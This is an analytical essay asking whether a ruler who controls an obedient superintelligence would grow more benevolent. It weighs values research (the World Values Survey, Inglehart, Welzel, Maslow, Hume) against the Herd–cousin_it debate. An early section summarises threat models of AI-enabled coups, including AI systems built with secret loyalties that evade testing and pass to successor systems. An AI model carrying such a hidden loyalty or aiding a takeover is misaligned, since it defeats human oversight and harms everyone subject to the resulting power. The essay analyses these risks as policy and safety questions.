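# Does security make rulers kinder? Values research and the case of a ruler beyond scarcity and threat

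## The claim that a ruler without threats would grow kinder

In values surveys repeated over more than forty years in about a hundred societies, people who grew up with enough to eat and little fear of violence tend to put more weight on tolerance, equality and individual choice than people who grew up poor or in danger. The largest of these surveys is the World Values Survey (WVS), which began in 1981. Ronald Inglehart, the American political scientist who led it for many years, attributed this pattern to existential security, a sense people usually form while growing up that they can take their own survival for granted.

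The pattern describes populations, but several writers on artificial intelligence have lately been arguing about a single person. Suppose one person controlled a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and it did whatever that person told it to do. That person could become a post-scarcity ruler, someone with lasting control over others who lacks no material good and faces no rival or revolt. The writers disagree about whether such a ruler would grow more benevolent, and the surveys look as if they might help answer the question. Benevolence here means willingness to use one's resources and restrain one's power for the good of others when nothing compels it. Feeding and protecting subjects because a ruler needs soldiers and taxes, as many rulers have done, does not count as benevolence in this sense.

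### How one person could come to hold such power

Even a dictator today depends on soldiers to obey, officials to carry out orders and a large workforce to keep the economy going. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI would remove this dependence, and they describe three ways a small group could exploit the change. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that answer to one person. The head of an AI company could build systems with a secret loyalty that no test detects, and those systems could pass it on to the ones they help design. Or a few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to develop weapons, plan strategy and break into computers. After the coup, the new ruler could replace even the allies who had helped.

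Control of this kind might last. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives three reasons: strikes have little force where nobody needs human labour, a government run by AI could preserve a dictator's values after the dictator's death, and a single world power would have no foreign enemies. None of this is certain, because AI developers might stay close to one another in capability or existing institutions might hold. But all the arguments about the ruler's character start from the case where neither happens.

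### Cruelty as a means to something else

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, first posted in January 2025, Forethought researcher Tom Davidson briefly suggested that such a ruler might behave better than expected. He was comparing an AI seizing the world with a human doing so with AI's help, and he was mostly pessimistic about the human. He wrote that people willing to seize the world are more likely than average to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and a lack of empathy), and that humans sometimes hurt others out of sadism or revenge, motives he thought less likely in an AI.

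Davidson still leaned towards thinking a human takeover worse than an AI takeover, but he raised one consideration on the other side. Bad people are often bad for instrumental reasons, threatening and cheating to get something they want. A world leader with amazing technology and material abundance would already have it, and so might act more morally once power is secure.

Rulers also have instrumental reasons to be kind, and security would weaken those too. In the comments on Davidson's original post of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one reader pointed out that conquerors were sometimes nice because they needed other people's cooperation to stay in power. 80,000 Hours notes that guaranteed power would end the rational motive for silencing or torturing dissidents, though spite and fanaticism would remain, and that it would also end any incentive to keep serving people whose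 interests had become inconvenient. Whether removing threats would make a ruler kinder or crueler therefore depends on what the ruler wants for its own sake.

The same reader called it "more or less a myth" that people have basic needs which they can finally satisfy before turning to the good of others. In rich countries, most people who have plenty to eat keep striving for more, and they give little of it to strangers. What counts as a need also expands over time; nobody would have called air conditioning a need two hundred years ago. Economists often model this by letting satisfaction grow with the logarithm of wealth. An extra dollar is then worth 1/W to a person with wealth W. This value shrinks as W grows but never reaches zero, so on this model a ruler never has enough. The model also implies, more favourably to Davidson, that a very rich ruler would hardly notice losing whatever they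 gave away.

### The debate between Herd and cousin_it

Seth Herd's *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026) makes a much stronger claim about artificial superintelligence (ASI). Herd writes about how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The essay grew out of a debate with a pseudonymous author, cousin_it. The two exchanged drafts in private and revised them in response to each other for about ten rounds over a month. They still disagreed when they stopped.

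Herd disputes the common claim that the most powerful people are the most cruel, and thinks their temperaments are only modestly worse than average. He grants that power and corruption have historically gone strongly together, but he blames the competition for power and thinks that secure power "probably purifies". He starts from the premise that most people, including most of those whom psychologists class as psychopaths, are "basically good", meaning only that they wish others well more than they wish them ill. He also thinks that character depends heavily on the circumstances people believe they are in, and that it changes over a lifetime more than people commonly assume. Every ruler so far has lived among rivals and flatterers and has faced death. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would be about as safe as anyone could be, so the instincts for defence and competition would rarely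 be triggered, and the ruler would have decades or centuries to reflect. A highly competent adviser would tell the ruler the truth on request. The ruler could ask for flattery instead, but would remember having asked, which Herd thinks would make this self-deception harder to keep up than the ordinary kind.

Herd uses "purify" to mean that a secure ruler's beliefs and values would become more coherent, which is a narrower claim than the word suggests. This is very good news if the resulting values amount to goodwill, and very bad news otherwise. He guesses that most people would end up near what he calls libertarian utilitarianism, with freedom and welfare for everybody and a lot of resources kept for the ruler's pet projects.

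Herd puts the chance of a good or very good long-run outcome at 90–99%, and the chance that the person who gains control is truly horrible, with horrible results, at 1–10%. These ranges leave almost no probability for a mediocre future. The figures are not based on data. Herd says he is very uncertain and found almost no earlier analysis of the question, and he thinks the transition could be rough. He would prefer that nobody build such a system before there are better plans, and he defends a single ruler mainly as less dangerous than a world where many people each have an AI capable of inventing new weapons.

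cousin_it starts from history, where subjects usually fared worse as power over them became more absolute, and gives Leopold II's treatment of the Congo as an example, to which Herd's reply is that no past ruler was ever secure. An overlord who needed nobody's labour might not want people around at all. He could create new creatures more to his taste, or select some humans and discard the rest. An overlord who meant well could still impose a religion or an ideology on everyone, and cousin_it mentions conversion therapy for gay people as the kind of thing a do-gooder might try. A wise AI adviser would be no protection, because rulers have always wanted yes-men and would insist on a yes-man AI. Surrounded by agreement, the ruler would drift towards self-aggrandizement and come to think of other people as less real.

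That last point contradicts Herd's view. Both writers expect long security to change a ruler's values, but they disagree about the direction. Herd partly concedes the point in a footnote, where he says that leaders collect sycophants, that people avoid those who raise painful questions, and that this tendency will lead some rulers to order their AI to flatter them. His prediction therefore depends heavily on the ruler wanting to hear the truth.

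One reader of the debate doubted that the ruler would improve even with an honest adviser, arguing that comfort breeds complacency. On this view, moral progress often comes through hard work and unpleasant emotions, which people mostly encounter by necessity or accident. A ruler who faced difficulty only by asking for it would have to want to be uncomfortable. The reader compared this ruler to a three-year-old who gets every wish from an AI and whose mind matures only on request. Few would expect that child to grow into a good adult.

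The reader also put the objection in terms of probability. Herd seems to imagine that each day there is some small chance ε that the ruler asks for help in becoming wiser. If ε stayed constant, the request would come sooner or later, because the chance that it has not come after n days is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero. But the ruler might first make some other request, such as a strange alteration of their own mind, after which ε is practically nil. If requests of that kind have a daily chance δ, the wise request comes first with a probability of roughly ε/(ε + δ). If δ is nine times as large as ε, that probability is about one in ten, and unlimited time does not raise it.

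In his answer, Herd did not defend the idea that the ruler would grow kinder. He wrote that he does not expect anyone to change their values, but that an average person's values, backed by great power and intelligence, would produce good things anyway. In his view, the ruler would only need to tell the superintelligence to make life better for people.

### Better values or cheaper generosity

This answer is in tension with the essay's claim that secure people "actually become better people" over time. The discussion tends to conflate two of Herd's arguments. One is that the ruler's values improve, and the other is that they stay the same but generosity requires so little sacrifice that weak goodwill is enough.

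A ruler might become more generous because their values improve or because giving requires less sacrifice. Suppose the ruler's satisfaction is u(c) + a·w, where c is the ruler's own consumption, w is the welfare of everyone else and a is the weight the ruler gives to it. If the ruler must give up p units of consumption to raise w by one unit, they will give as long as a is greater than p·u′(c), the satisfaction lost by giving. Better values raise a. In the second case, a stays the same but p·u′(c) falls towards zero, because the superintelligence does the work (p is tiny) and the ruler already owns nearly everything (u′(c) is tiny), so any positive a eventually exceeds it.

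But a may be negative, and cruelty becomes easy at the same time as kindness. In a discussion under *Alignment to evil* (2026), one participant argued that even a tiny interest in other people's well-being would do a great deal of good if a superintelligence acted on it. Another replied that a tiny interest in their suffering would do as much harm, and added that people easily combine warmth towards those inside their moral circle with sadism towards those outside it. If so, a varies from group to group, and a ruler whose average a is positive could still make life terrible for the groups outside the circle. Over a very long reign, the circle might widen, as the first participant hoped, or shrink as the ruler grew callous, which again depends on how the ruler's values change.

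A commenter under Herd's essay called his case wishful thinking. The commenter wrote that ordinary evil consists in hurting others for some small profit or pleasure, and that it is no comfort that our overlords would hurt us only when they enjoyed it. Herd replied that profit would no longer be a motive, and that even powerful people usually have more empathy than sadism. His reply addresses profit better than pleasure. A ruler who enjoys dominating people can get that enjoyment only by harming them, however much the economy produces. Herd accepts something close to this elsewhere in the debate, when he says that competition for social standing could outlast competition for goods.

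Research on how security changes values bears only on the first argument, about an uprising. It cannot show that generosity will require little sacrifice, or that this would be enough to make a ruler kinder.

### From the surveys to a single ruler

Herd rests his case on psychology in general, which he thinks supports it "albeit indirectly", and does not appeal to the WVS. Reading the surveys as support for him is a further inference, which others in the debate about the long-run future have come closer to making. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill consider the WVS as a ground for hope that most people with power will converge on the right moral view. They report that a surprising number of readers of their drafts thought even a global dictator might do so. They judge the trend in values to be at best a weak argument. Modern people approve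 of modern values, so their approval is poor evidence that values have improved. And if liberal values spread because they suited industrial and post-industrial economies, the trend may stop once human labour has no economic value. According to *What can we learn from the empirical social science*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the chapter on how values change in MacAskill's earlier book, *What We Owe the Future*, seems to make no reference to Inglehart or the WVS.

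To get from the surveys to a kinder ruler, one has to accept five things:

1. *Security changes values.* Safe societies differ from unsafe ones in schooling, religion and much else. Security itself has to be doing the work, as Inglehart's scarcity hypothesis (people give most value to what is in short supply) would have it.
2. *The change is towards benevolence.* Tolerating a neighbour's private life costs very little. A person may become more tolerant in this sense and no more willing to give anything up for the neighbour.
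3. *It happens within one adult's life.* Inglehart's socialization hypothesis, that basic values reflect the conditions of one's youth and change little afterwards, is awkward for anyone who expects a ruler to mellow after taking power at fifty.
4. *It happens to people with unchecked power.* Nearly everyone who answers a values survey lives under laws and among people who can answer back.
5. *It governs conduct.* What people tell an interviewer about equality and what they do with a subordinate may be quite different things.

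The claim requires all five steps to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If any step failed, the argument that such a ruler could be generous with little sacrifice would be unaffected, because it depends on the wishes the ruler already has.

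## Why security is supposed to change values

The idea that people would be kinder if they had enough is much older than values surveys. In *Of Justice*, a section of the *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined that nature gave everyone all they could want without any work. He thought the social virtues would then flourish and "receive tenfold encrease", except for justice, by which he mainly meant respect for property. Nobody would insist that an object was theirs if they could reach out and get another as good, just as nobody claims air now.

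Hume gives no evidence for the tenfold increase and says only that it seems evident. He was more interested in showing that people keep the rules of justice because the rules are useful to them. Another case he imagined to show this is much closer to that of a post-scarcity ruler. In it, creatures live among us who can reason but are too weak ever to resist us or make us feel their anger. Hume thought that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice, and they would keep their possessions only as long as we allowed it. Our "compassion and kindness" would be "the only check" on our will. He adds that Europeans had imagined themselves in this position towards the native peoples of America, and had thrown off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity".

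In Hume's first case, everybody has plenty and nobody rules. In his second, one side has total command, but he does not say that it has plenty. A post-scarcity ruler would have both plenty and total command. Unlike the colonists, who wanted land and labour, such a ruler would need neither, which would help the subjects. But Hume gives no reason to think that plenty would make someone in command more compassionate. On his account, the subjects would have no rights and would depend entirely on the ruler's kindness.

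### Maslow's order of needs

The American psychologist Abraham Maslow supplied a mechanism in *A Theory of Human Motivation* (1943). Drawing mostly on clinical experience, he arranged human needs in an order: bodily needs such as food, then safety, love, esteem, and finally "self-actualization", the wish to become everything one is capable of becoming. A starving person thinks about little except food. Once that person eats regularly, food stops driving their behaviour and safety takes over, because "a want that is satisfied is no longer a want". Maslow thought the change was gradual. He suggested, with figures he made up for illustration, that an average citizen might have satisfied 85% of their bodily needs, 70% of their safety needs and 10% of their need for self-actualization.

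Maslow puts self-actualization, not goodness, at the top of this order. His examples are a musician making music, an athlete, an inventor and an ideal mother. Someone with a talent for commanding other people could presumably self-actualize by doing so. He does say that the need for love includes giving it, and that people whose needs were met early in life can stand up for the truth even at great personal loss. But he thinks the first two years of life matter most for this kind of strength, and that people who were once deprived react differently to later plenty than people who never were.

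Two of Maslow's exceptions matter for a ruler. He believed that people with a "psychopathic personality" had been starved of love in their first months and had permanently lost the ability to give or receive affection. If he was right, later comfort would not help them. He also noticed that people who have never been chronically hungry tend to underestimate hunger and see food as rather unimportant. A ruler who has wanted for nothing for a century might come to underestimate their subjects' needs in the same way.

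### Scarcity and socialization

Inglehart, in *The Silent Revolution in Europe* (1971), used Maslow's order of needs to explain differences between generations. His example was a man lost in a desert, who can think only of water. Once the man has water he looks for food, and once he has enough food he may build up comfortable savings. After that he may want expensive things, mostly to raise his standing among acquaintances who have less. Inglehart thought that many younger middle-class Europeans had gone beyond even this stage. They took economic security for granted and cared more about belonging and about intellectual and aesthetic goals.

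This is the scarcity hypothesis, which Inglehart (2008) compares to diminishing marginal utility in *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006*. He adds that what counts is a person's sense of security, which depends on the welfare state and the general mood of a society as well as on income.

A footnote in the 1971 article bears more directly on kindness. It describes a conscientious objector in a starvation experiment who gradually lost interest in social welfare work after some weeks on very little food. If this is typical, severe deprivation reduces concern for others, and ending it lets that concern return. It does not follow that concern keeps growing as a person goes from comfortable to unimaginably rich. Anyone in a position to seize control of a superintelligence has probably been eating well for years, so any concern lost to hunger would already have returned.

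Inglehart did not think that people's values change soon after their circumstances do, as the scarcity hypothesis alone would imply. He therefore added the socialization hypothesis, which ties values to youth. His example, which he admitted was extreme, is a miser who was poor as a child, saw hard work and thrift as the way out, and went on piling up money long after he had enough. The example shows how the two hypotheses fit together, since the miser still behaves as if his needs were unmet.

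### How an average rises when nobody changes

Even if adults keep the values of their youth, a society's values can change as younger generations replace older ones, a process called cohort replacement. Suppose a society has five adult age groups of equal size, and each group has an average score between 0 and 1 for how much its members value individual freedom. Each generation grew up somewhat safer than the one before, so younger groups score higher. Every twelve years the oldest group dies and a new one reaches adulthood. The first new group and all later ones score 0.7, because growing up gets no safer after the first new group.

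| | Ages 20–31 | 32–43 | 44–55 | 56–67 | 68–79 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| 12 years later | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| 24 years later | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.58 |

The people who were between 44 and 55 at the start scored 0.4 then and still score 0.4 in their seventies. The average has risen from 0.40 to 0.58 even though nobody has changed their mind. With k groups of equal size, each replacement raises the average by (new − old)/k, where "new" is the score of the entering group and "old" is the score of the leaving group. The average keeps rising for decades after youth stops getting safer, until everyone alive scores 0.7.

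Something like this seems to have happened in Western Europe. In 1970 Inglehart asked people in six countries to pick the two most desirable of four national goals. He called people "materialists" if they picked order and stable prices, and "post-materialists" if they picked free speech and more say in political decisions. Among those aged 65 or older, materialists were about twelve times as numerous as post-materialists. Among people under 25, post-materialists were slightly more numerous. Aging does not seem to explain this difference, because Inglehart followed the same birth cohorts over 35 years and found no tendency for them to become more materialist. Materialists had once outnumbered post-materialists by four to one across the six countries, but by 2006 post-materialists were slightly more numerous.

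Cohort replacement cannot improve a single ruler's values. In the formula above, a ruler is a society of one person, so the change is zero until someone else takes over. If medicine kept a whole population alive indefinitely and few new people arrived, the average of its values would stop changing too.

### Welzel's ladder of freedoms

In *Freedom Rising* (2013), Christian Welzel, a German political scientist who worked with Inglehart for many years, gives a different account of why security matters. He focuses mainly on emancipative values, meaning support for personal autonomy, gender equality, free choice in private life and a say for ordinary people. He explains their growth in steps.

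People first acquire what he calls action resources. *The Human Empowerment Sequence and the Development of Libertarian Values* (Dunn, Griffiths and Lamb, 2017) summarizes these as material resources such as tools and income, intellectual resources such as knowledge and skills, and connective resources such as networks of contacts. Freedoms then become more useful. The right to publish, for example, is of little use to someone who cannot read.

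Welzel (2014), in slides for a talk on the book, calls the next step the "utility-value link", meaning that people tend to value whatever helps them manage life in their circumstances. He thinks evolution gave humans this tendency because it keeps their values in touch with reality. So as freedoms become useful, people come to care about them. Finally, they demand legal guarantees and put pressure on governments until they get them. Welzel compares this to climbing a ladder, with people moving up a rung as soon as they can.

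This explains why people want freedom for themselves, but emancipative values also include freedom for other people. Welzel explains that part with what he calls the solidarity thesis. Resources that people have in common with most of their society strengthen these values much more than resources they have beyond everyone else's. The reason given in *Emancipating Sexuality* (Alexander, Inglehart and Welzel, 2015) is that it is easier to respect other people's freedoms if they respect yours in return. This exchange can spread only where most people have a use for those freedoms.

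They tested a version of this on about 132,000 people in 89 societies, looking only at sexual freedoms (acceptance of homosexuality, abortion and divorce). They put every variable on a scale from 0 to 1 and separated how secular a person's country was from how much more or less secular that person was than their compatriots. In simplified form, with the other influences left out, their model says:

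support = 0.46 × (national average) + 0.18 × (own secularism − national average)

Support therefore rose much more with the secularism people shared with their society than with the secularism that set them apart from it. This fits the solidarity thesis only loosely, because secularism is not a resource and the 0.46 may include the effects of some of the many other differences between secular and religious countries.

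Alexander and colleagues also found that better life opportunities (longer lives, more schooling and higher incomes, for example) went with support for sexual freedoms mostly where religion had weakened too. The coefficient for these opportunities fell from 0.34 to 0.09 once the model included how secular each society was. This suggests that, at least on sexual freedoms, a devout person would not become more tolerant just by becoming safer.

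### What the theory predicts for a ruler

Under the socialization hypothesis, someone who gains total and permanent security at 55 should keep more or less the values of their youth. If they grew up in war or poverty, they may resemble the miser and go on guarding against threats that no longer exist. If they grew up in a rich and peaceful country, they already have whatever tolerance a secure childhood gives people, and more security should add little. The theory therefore gives some reason to prefer a ruler who had a safe childhood, but no reason to expect any ruler to improve after taking power.

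The solidarity thesis helps the optimist even less. A ruler's resources are the extreme case of resources that one person has beyond what everyone else has. If the ruler made everybody rich, the subjects might come to value one another's freedoms, as people in rich societies do. But the ruler would first have to be generous enough to share, and the argument was supposed to explain that generosity.

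According to the utility-value link, people value what is useful to them. An unchecked ruler can already say anything, go anywhere and live in any way they like, and nobody can take these freedoms away. Legal guarantees are useful to people who might otherwise lose their freedoms, so they would be no use to the ruler. Guarantees for everyone else would limit what the ruler could do. If the link holds, the ruler should be indifferent to universal freedom, or opposed to it.

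This is less surprising given the role of rulers in Welzel's sequence. Ordinary people acquire resources, come to value freedom and press those in power to guarantee it. Rulers only have to yield to that pressure; they don't have to become kinder. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would not have to yield, so the last step would fail even if every subject held emancipative values.

Such values might still reach the ruler by one route, which Welzel calls contagion. Dunn and colleagues explain that as the values spread, people whose own circumstances would not have produced them start to adopt them because they meet them everywhere and feel social pressure to conform. A ruler who lived among free-spoken people might pick up their values this way, but the ruler would choose the company and could ignore the pressure.

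### Whether centuries could outlast a childhood

The optimist's best reply is that all this evidence that values are stable comes from ordinary lifespans. Herd argues that a ruler's initial values will matter much less than where decades or centuries of reflection lead.

Even very slow change could add up over such a period. Suppose that each year a person closes 1% of the remaining gap between their values and the values their present circumstances encourage. After 30 years about 74% of the original gap remains, and a researcher might reasonably report that adults change little. After 300 years only about 5% remains. So the socialization hypothesis could be roughly true of everyone who has answered a survey and still poorly predict the values of a ruler who lives for centuries.

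Adults also seem to change more than Inglehart's early work suggested. Alexander and colleagues found that in the eleven rich countries with the longest records, every birth cohort became more accepting of sexual freedoms as it aged, although the gaps between cohorts remained. Duch and Taylor (1993), in *Postmaterialism and the Economic Condition*, rejected the socialization hypothesis. In their analysis of European surveys, economic security in youth had no significant effect on post-materialist values later in life. Education explained why younger people scored higher, and the only economic conditions that mattered were those at the time of the interview.

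Dunn and colleagues disagree. They read Welzel's theory as implying that values are equally changeable at any age, and object that other research finds them fairly stable after early adulthood. They suspect that many of Welzel's questions, such as whether men make better political leaders, measure attitudes to particular things, which shift more easily than the values underneath. If so, a change in the answers need not mean that people's underlying values have changed. This disagreement is hard to settle with surveys that question new people each time. Lottery winners provide a more direct test because they become rich as adults.

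Slow change may also have a limit. Inglehart found that high inflation made all cohorts more materialist for a while, but that they later returned to about their earlier levels. If each person's level is fixed in youth and circumstances can move them only a limited distance from it, permanent security would keep a ruler's values slightly away from that level, but more centuries of security would not move them further. Nobody has data that could distinguish this from the 1% model over 300 years.

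Even if the 1% model is right, it describes only how fast values change. A long reign gives a ruler's values time to move wherever circumstances push them, and according to the utility-value link, an unchecked ruler's circumstances do not push towards concern for other people's freedom. Herd's hope depends on reflection with a truthful adviser, which is not part of Inglehart's theory or Welzel's, so neither theory explains why it would work.

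### What abundance cannot supply

Maslow's order of needs suggests a further problem. If satisfied needs stop mattering, the unsatisfied ones should come to dominate a person's life, and a superintelligence cannot satisfy every need by producing more. The clearest example is rank, because only one person in a hundred can be first, however rich they all become. Esteem comes after safety and love in Maslow's order, and Inglehart lists it among the goals that people emphasize more under prosperity. Inglehart's theory therefore gives some reason to expect a very secure person to care more about esteem than an insecure one.

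A ruler would already have the most power, but Maslow thought that firm self-esteem had to rest on real ability, achievement and the respect of others. These would be hard for the ruler to get, because the superintelligence would be doing the work, and praise from people who depend on the ruler for everything would be difficult to believe.

A reader of the debate between Herd and cousin_it similarly objected that many people today are already almost completely safe, yet are still anxious and worry about what others think of them. The reader asked whether a dictator wouldn't want to shape culture and opinion so that people kept admiring him.

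Herd called this a good point, but answered that worrying about one's reputation is far less stressful than fearing that one's family will be tortured after a coup. He also thought the wish for approval could benefit the subjects, since the simplest way to be well liked is to give people what they want. A ruler could instead have the superintelligence make everyone think highly of him. Herd thought this need not be very harmful in itself, but would not really satisfy someone who wants approval. He admitted that being horrible can win status with some crowds.

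The answer is plausible for a ruler who wants to be loved by everyone. Such a ruler would have a reason to treat people well even without caring about them for their own sake, but only as long as their opinion mattered to the ruler. A ruler who cares only about the opinion of a small circle, or of followers who share a hatred, would have no such reason to treat anyone else well.

Some kinds of status also require other people to have less. Inglehart's man from the desert, once well fed, wants fine things to stand above his poorer acquaintances, and he would lose that advantage if they became as rich as he was. Hume complained that one person's frivolous vanity often costs more than the bread of many families. A post-scarcity ruler could afford to feed those families and might still want them to stay visibly beneath him.

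## What the World Values Survey measures and finds

Most of the evidence for Inglehart's and Welzel's theories comes from the World Values Survey. Research teams in each country give a common questionnaire to a national sample, and some years later they give much of it to a new sample. Because each round samples different people, the survey can show that the average Swede answers differently now than in 1981, but not whether any particular Swede has changed.

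The first wave, in the early 1980s, covered about two dozen societies. The seventh ran from 2017 to 2022 and had 97,220 respondents in 66 countries and territories, according to GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*. Adding the European Values Study, a sister survey that shares many of the questions, brings the total to about 157,000 respondents in 92 countries and territories. *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's, puts the total since 1981 at more than 450,000 people in 120 countries.

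An eighth wave began in January 2024 and is planned to run through 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *World Values Survey* page. A few countries have already published their own results. In Greece, for example, the research organisation diaNEOsis found more interest in politics in 2025 than in the previous wave. But in May 2026 the World Values Survey's news listed no international data from the eighth wave, so comparisons between countries still depend on earlier waves.

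### Turning twelve answers into one score

Welzel's index of emancipative values uses twelve questions in four groups of three. The table shows how an imaginary respondent, Ana, would score under the coding rules Welzel published with *Freedom Rising*, which convert each answer to a number between 0 and 1.

| Group | Questions | Ana's answers | Item scores | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Which qualities should children learn at home? (Independence and imagination count for the index, obedience against it.) | Picks independence and obedience, leaves out imagination | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 |
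| Equality | Do men have more right to scarce jobs? Does university matter more for boys? Do men make better political leaders? | Disagrees; strongly disagrees; strongly agrees | 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 |
| Choice | Can homosexuality, abortion and divorce be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always)? | 4, 4, 7 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Voice | Which aims should the country put first and second? (More say in government, free speech and more say at work count.) | Puts more say in government first, picks neither of the others | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 |

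The rule for the choice questions is (answer − 1)/9, so Ana's 7 on divorce becomes 6/9. Her overall score is the average of the four groups, (0.33 + 0.67 + 0.44 + 0.33)/4, or about 0.44. This is close to the average of 0.42 across 96 societies surveyed between 1995 and 2005.

Each question carries a twelfth of the weight, so someone who changed their answer to only one question, from one extreme to the other, would move by about 0.08. Many of the differences that researchers argue about are smaller than that.

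### Countries, generations and decades

Average scores differ widely between countries. Sweden averaged 0.75 in 2005–07, the United States 0.51 and China 0.34, while Nigeria averaged 0.20 a few years earlier. Much of this variation is associated with development. In one of Welzel's models, covering about 112,000 people in 86 societies, moving from the bottom to the top of a scale of technological advancement is associated with a score 0.23 higher among countries of similar religious heritage. A Protestant rather than Muslim heritage is associated with up to another 0.17. Together, technological advancement and religious heritage account for 66% of the variation between countries.

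Younger people score higher than older people in nearly every society, by 0.09 on average. The gap tends to be wider where scores are already high. Welzel estimates that younger people average about 0.36 in societies where older people average 0.30, and about 0.71 where older people average 0.60.

Averages have also risen in most places with a long record:

| Country | Earliest survey | Latest survey (up to 2007) | Change |
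|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 0.41 (1981–83) | 0.75 (2005–07) | +0.34 |
| United States | 0.34 (1981–83) | 0.51 (2005–07) | +0.17 |
| Japan | 0.36 (1981–83) | 0.51 (2005–07) | +0.15 |
| India | 0.28 (1989–91) | 0.37 (2005–07) | +0.09 |
| Russia | 0.39 (1989–91) | 0.39 (2005–07) | 0.00 |
| Nigeria | 0.24 (1989–91) | 0.20 (1999–2001) | −0.04 |
| China | 0.43 (1989–91) | 0.34 (2005–07) | −0.09 |

Welzel lists 52 societies of this kind. The average rose by at least 0.05 in 41 of them, hardly changed in ten, and fell in China. In eleven rich countries, he checked whether a single topic was responsible and found that scores had risen on all four groups of questions, by amounts ranging from 0.10 for equality to 0.19 for choice. He attributes dips along the way to shocks such as German reunification, Argentina's financial crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001, as one would expect if people's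 sense of security matters.

### Rich countries and rich people

These findings are averages, whereas a ruler is one person who becomes extremely rich and safe in a particular country. A more relevant question is whether rich people hold more emancipative values than poorer people in the same country.

Richer people probably do score higher than their compatriots, but not by much. Occupation is a rough stand-in for income, and within the same country white-collar workers score on average only 0.05 higher than blue-collar workers. That gap is roughly a third of the standard deviation among individuals in a typical country, which is about 0.16. If half the workers had each kind of job, the correlation between occupation and values would be about 0.15, and occupation would account for about 2% of the differences between people. The corresponding correlation for countries, using Welzel's 66%,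 is about 0.81. Even sex, age, education and religious identity together account for only about 11% of the differences between compatriots.

Both numbers can be right. Suppose everyone in a rich country scores about 0.60 and everyone in a poor country scores about 0.30, whatever they earn. Wealth then predicts values perfectly between the countries but not at all within either one, and someone in the poor country who wins a fortune and stays there still scores about 0.30. Something that people in the rich country share, perhaps its schools, laws or customs, would be producing the higher score. Researchers call it the ecological fallacy to assume that a correlation between countries also holds among the people within them.

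Real countries are less extreme than this, but Welzel found a similar pattern for education. Educated people score higher than uneducated people in Iraq, Taiwan and Sweden, but the gaps between the three countries are at least as large among the educated as among the uneducated.

Welzel and Inglehart reply that individual answers are noisy. People misunderstand questions or answer carelessly, and these errors weaken correlations between individuals but mostly cancel out in a national average. They are right about the noise, but it can explain only part of the gap. If a fraction s of the variance in individual scores is real, noise multiplies the true correlation by √s. To shrink the correlation from 0.81 to 0.15, more than 96% of the variation between compatriots would have to be noise. An index that noisy could hardly detect differences between generations as reliably as this one does.

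So the strong correlation provides very little support for the optimist's view. It suggests that a ruler from a rich country will probably have more tolerant views than a ruler from a poor one, as the socialization hypothesis would also suggest, but it isn't evidence that making one person richer than everyone else would make that person more tolerant.

### Other people's freedom and their welfare

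Suppose Ana took control of a superintelligence. Her subjects could learn something from her score about whether she would let them divorce or send their daughters to university, but almost nothing about whether she would feed them, forgive them for plotting against her, or give up power. None of the twelve questions concerns giving or mercy. The voice questions come closest to restraint in the use of power, but they are about what a country should aim for, and most respondents are thinking about other people's power when they answer.

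The index seems good at identifying people who resist authority. *Why the Future Is (Still) Democratic* (Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert, 2022) reports that emancipative values had a significant effect on peaceful protest in 334 of 368 national surveys, including surveys in repressive countries. In every region, people who hold these values more strongly are also less keen on strong leaders who don't have to bother with parliaments and elections. These findings are encouraging about how such people would behave as subjects, but they don't show whether people who dislike being dominated also dislike dominating others, and very few respondents have been in a position to dominate.

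The World Values Survey asks about one abuse of power, whether an official can ever justifiably accept a bribe. Welzel puts this question in a different index, of secular values, where any answer other than "never" counts as more secular. He has a theoretical reason for this, since he is measuring distance from established norms, but it shows how different liberal views about authority can be from scruples about using it.

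Trust in other people is perhaps closer to benevolence, and it used to be part of the measure. Inglehart and Welzel's older index of self-expression values combined tolerance, post-materialist goals and signing petitions with trust and happiness. Welzel checked how well each part fitted with the rest in ten groups of countries, using loadings, which run from −1 to 1 and show how closely an item follows what the items have in common. Trust fitted moderately well in the West and in sub-Saharan Africa, with loadings of 0.41 to 0.53. In the mostly Muslim countries of the Middle East and North Africa, and in South and Southeast Asia, the loadings were about −0.26, so people with more self-expressive views there tended to trust others slightly less. Welzel left trust out of the new index, which made it a cleaner measure of emancipative values but took it even further from goodwill towards strangers.

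Measures of altruism have to come from other surveys. The Global Preferences Survey asked some 80,000 people in 76 countries how much of a windfall they would donate to a good cause. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk et al., 2018) reports that preferences such as altruism and patience differ more between people in the same country than between countries. National wealth therefore cannot explain most of the difference in generosity between people, even if rich countries turned out to be more generous on average. Respondents give nothing up when they name a hypothetical donation, but the question is at least about giving something away.

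Some evidence supports the optimist's view. Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, cites research linking emancipative values to more trust between people, more tolerance of minorities, and less violence within and between countries. But citizens with these values also restrain their governments, so the rulers of a peaceful country might not be peaceful if left alone. Welzel (2021), in *Why the Future Is Democratic*, is also wary of depending on rulers' goodwill. He writes that benevolent elites may sustain a democracy where the public does not hold these values, but that such a democracy has no defence if the elites are later tempted by authoritarianism.

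### Whether a score means the same thing everywhere

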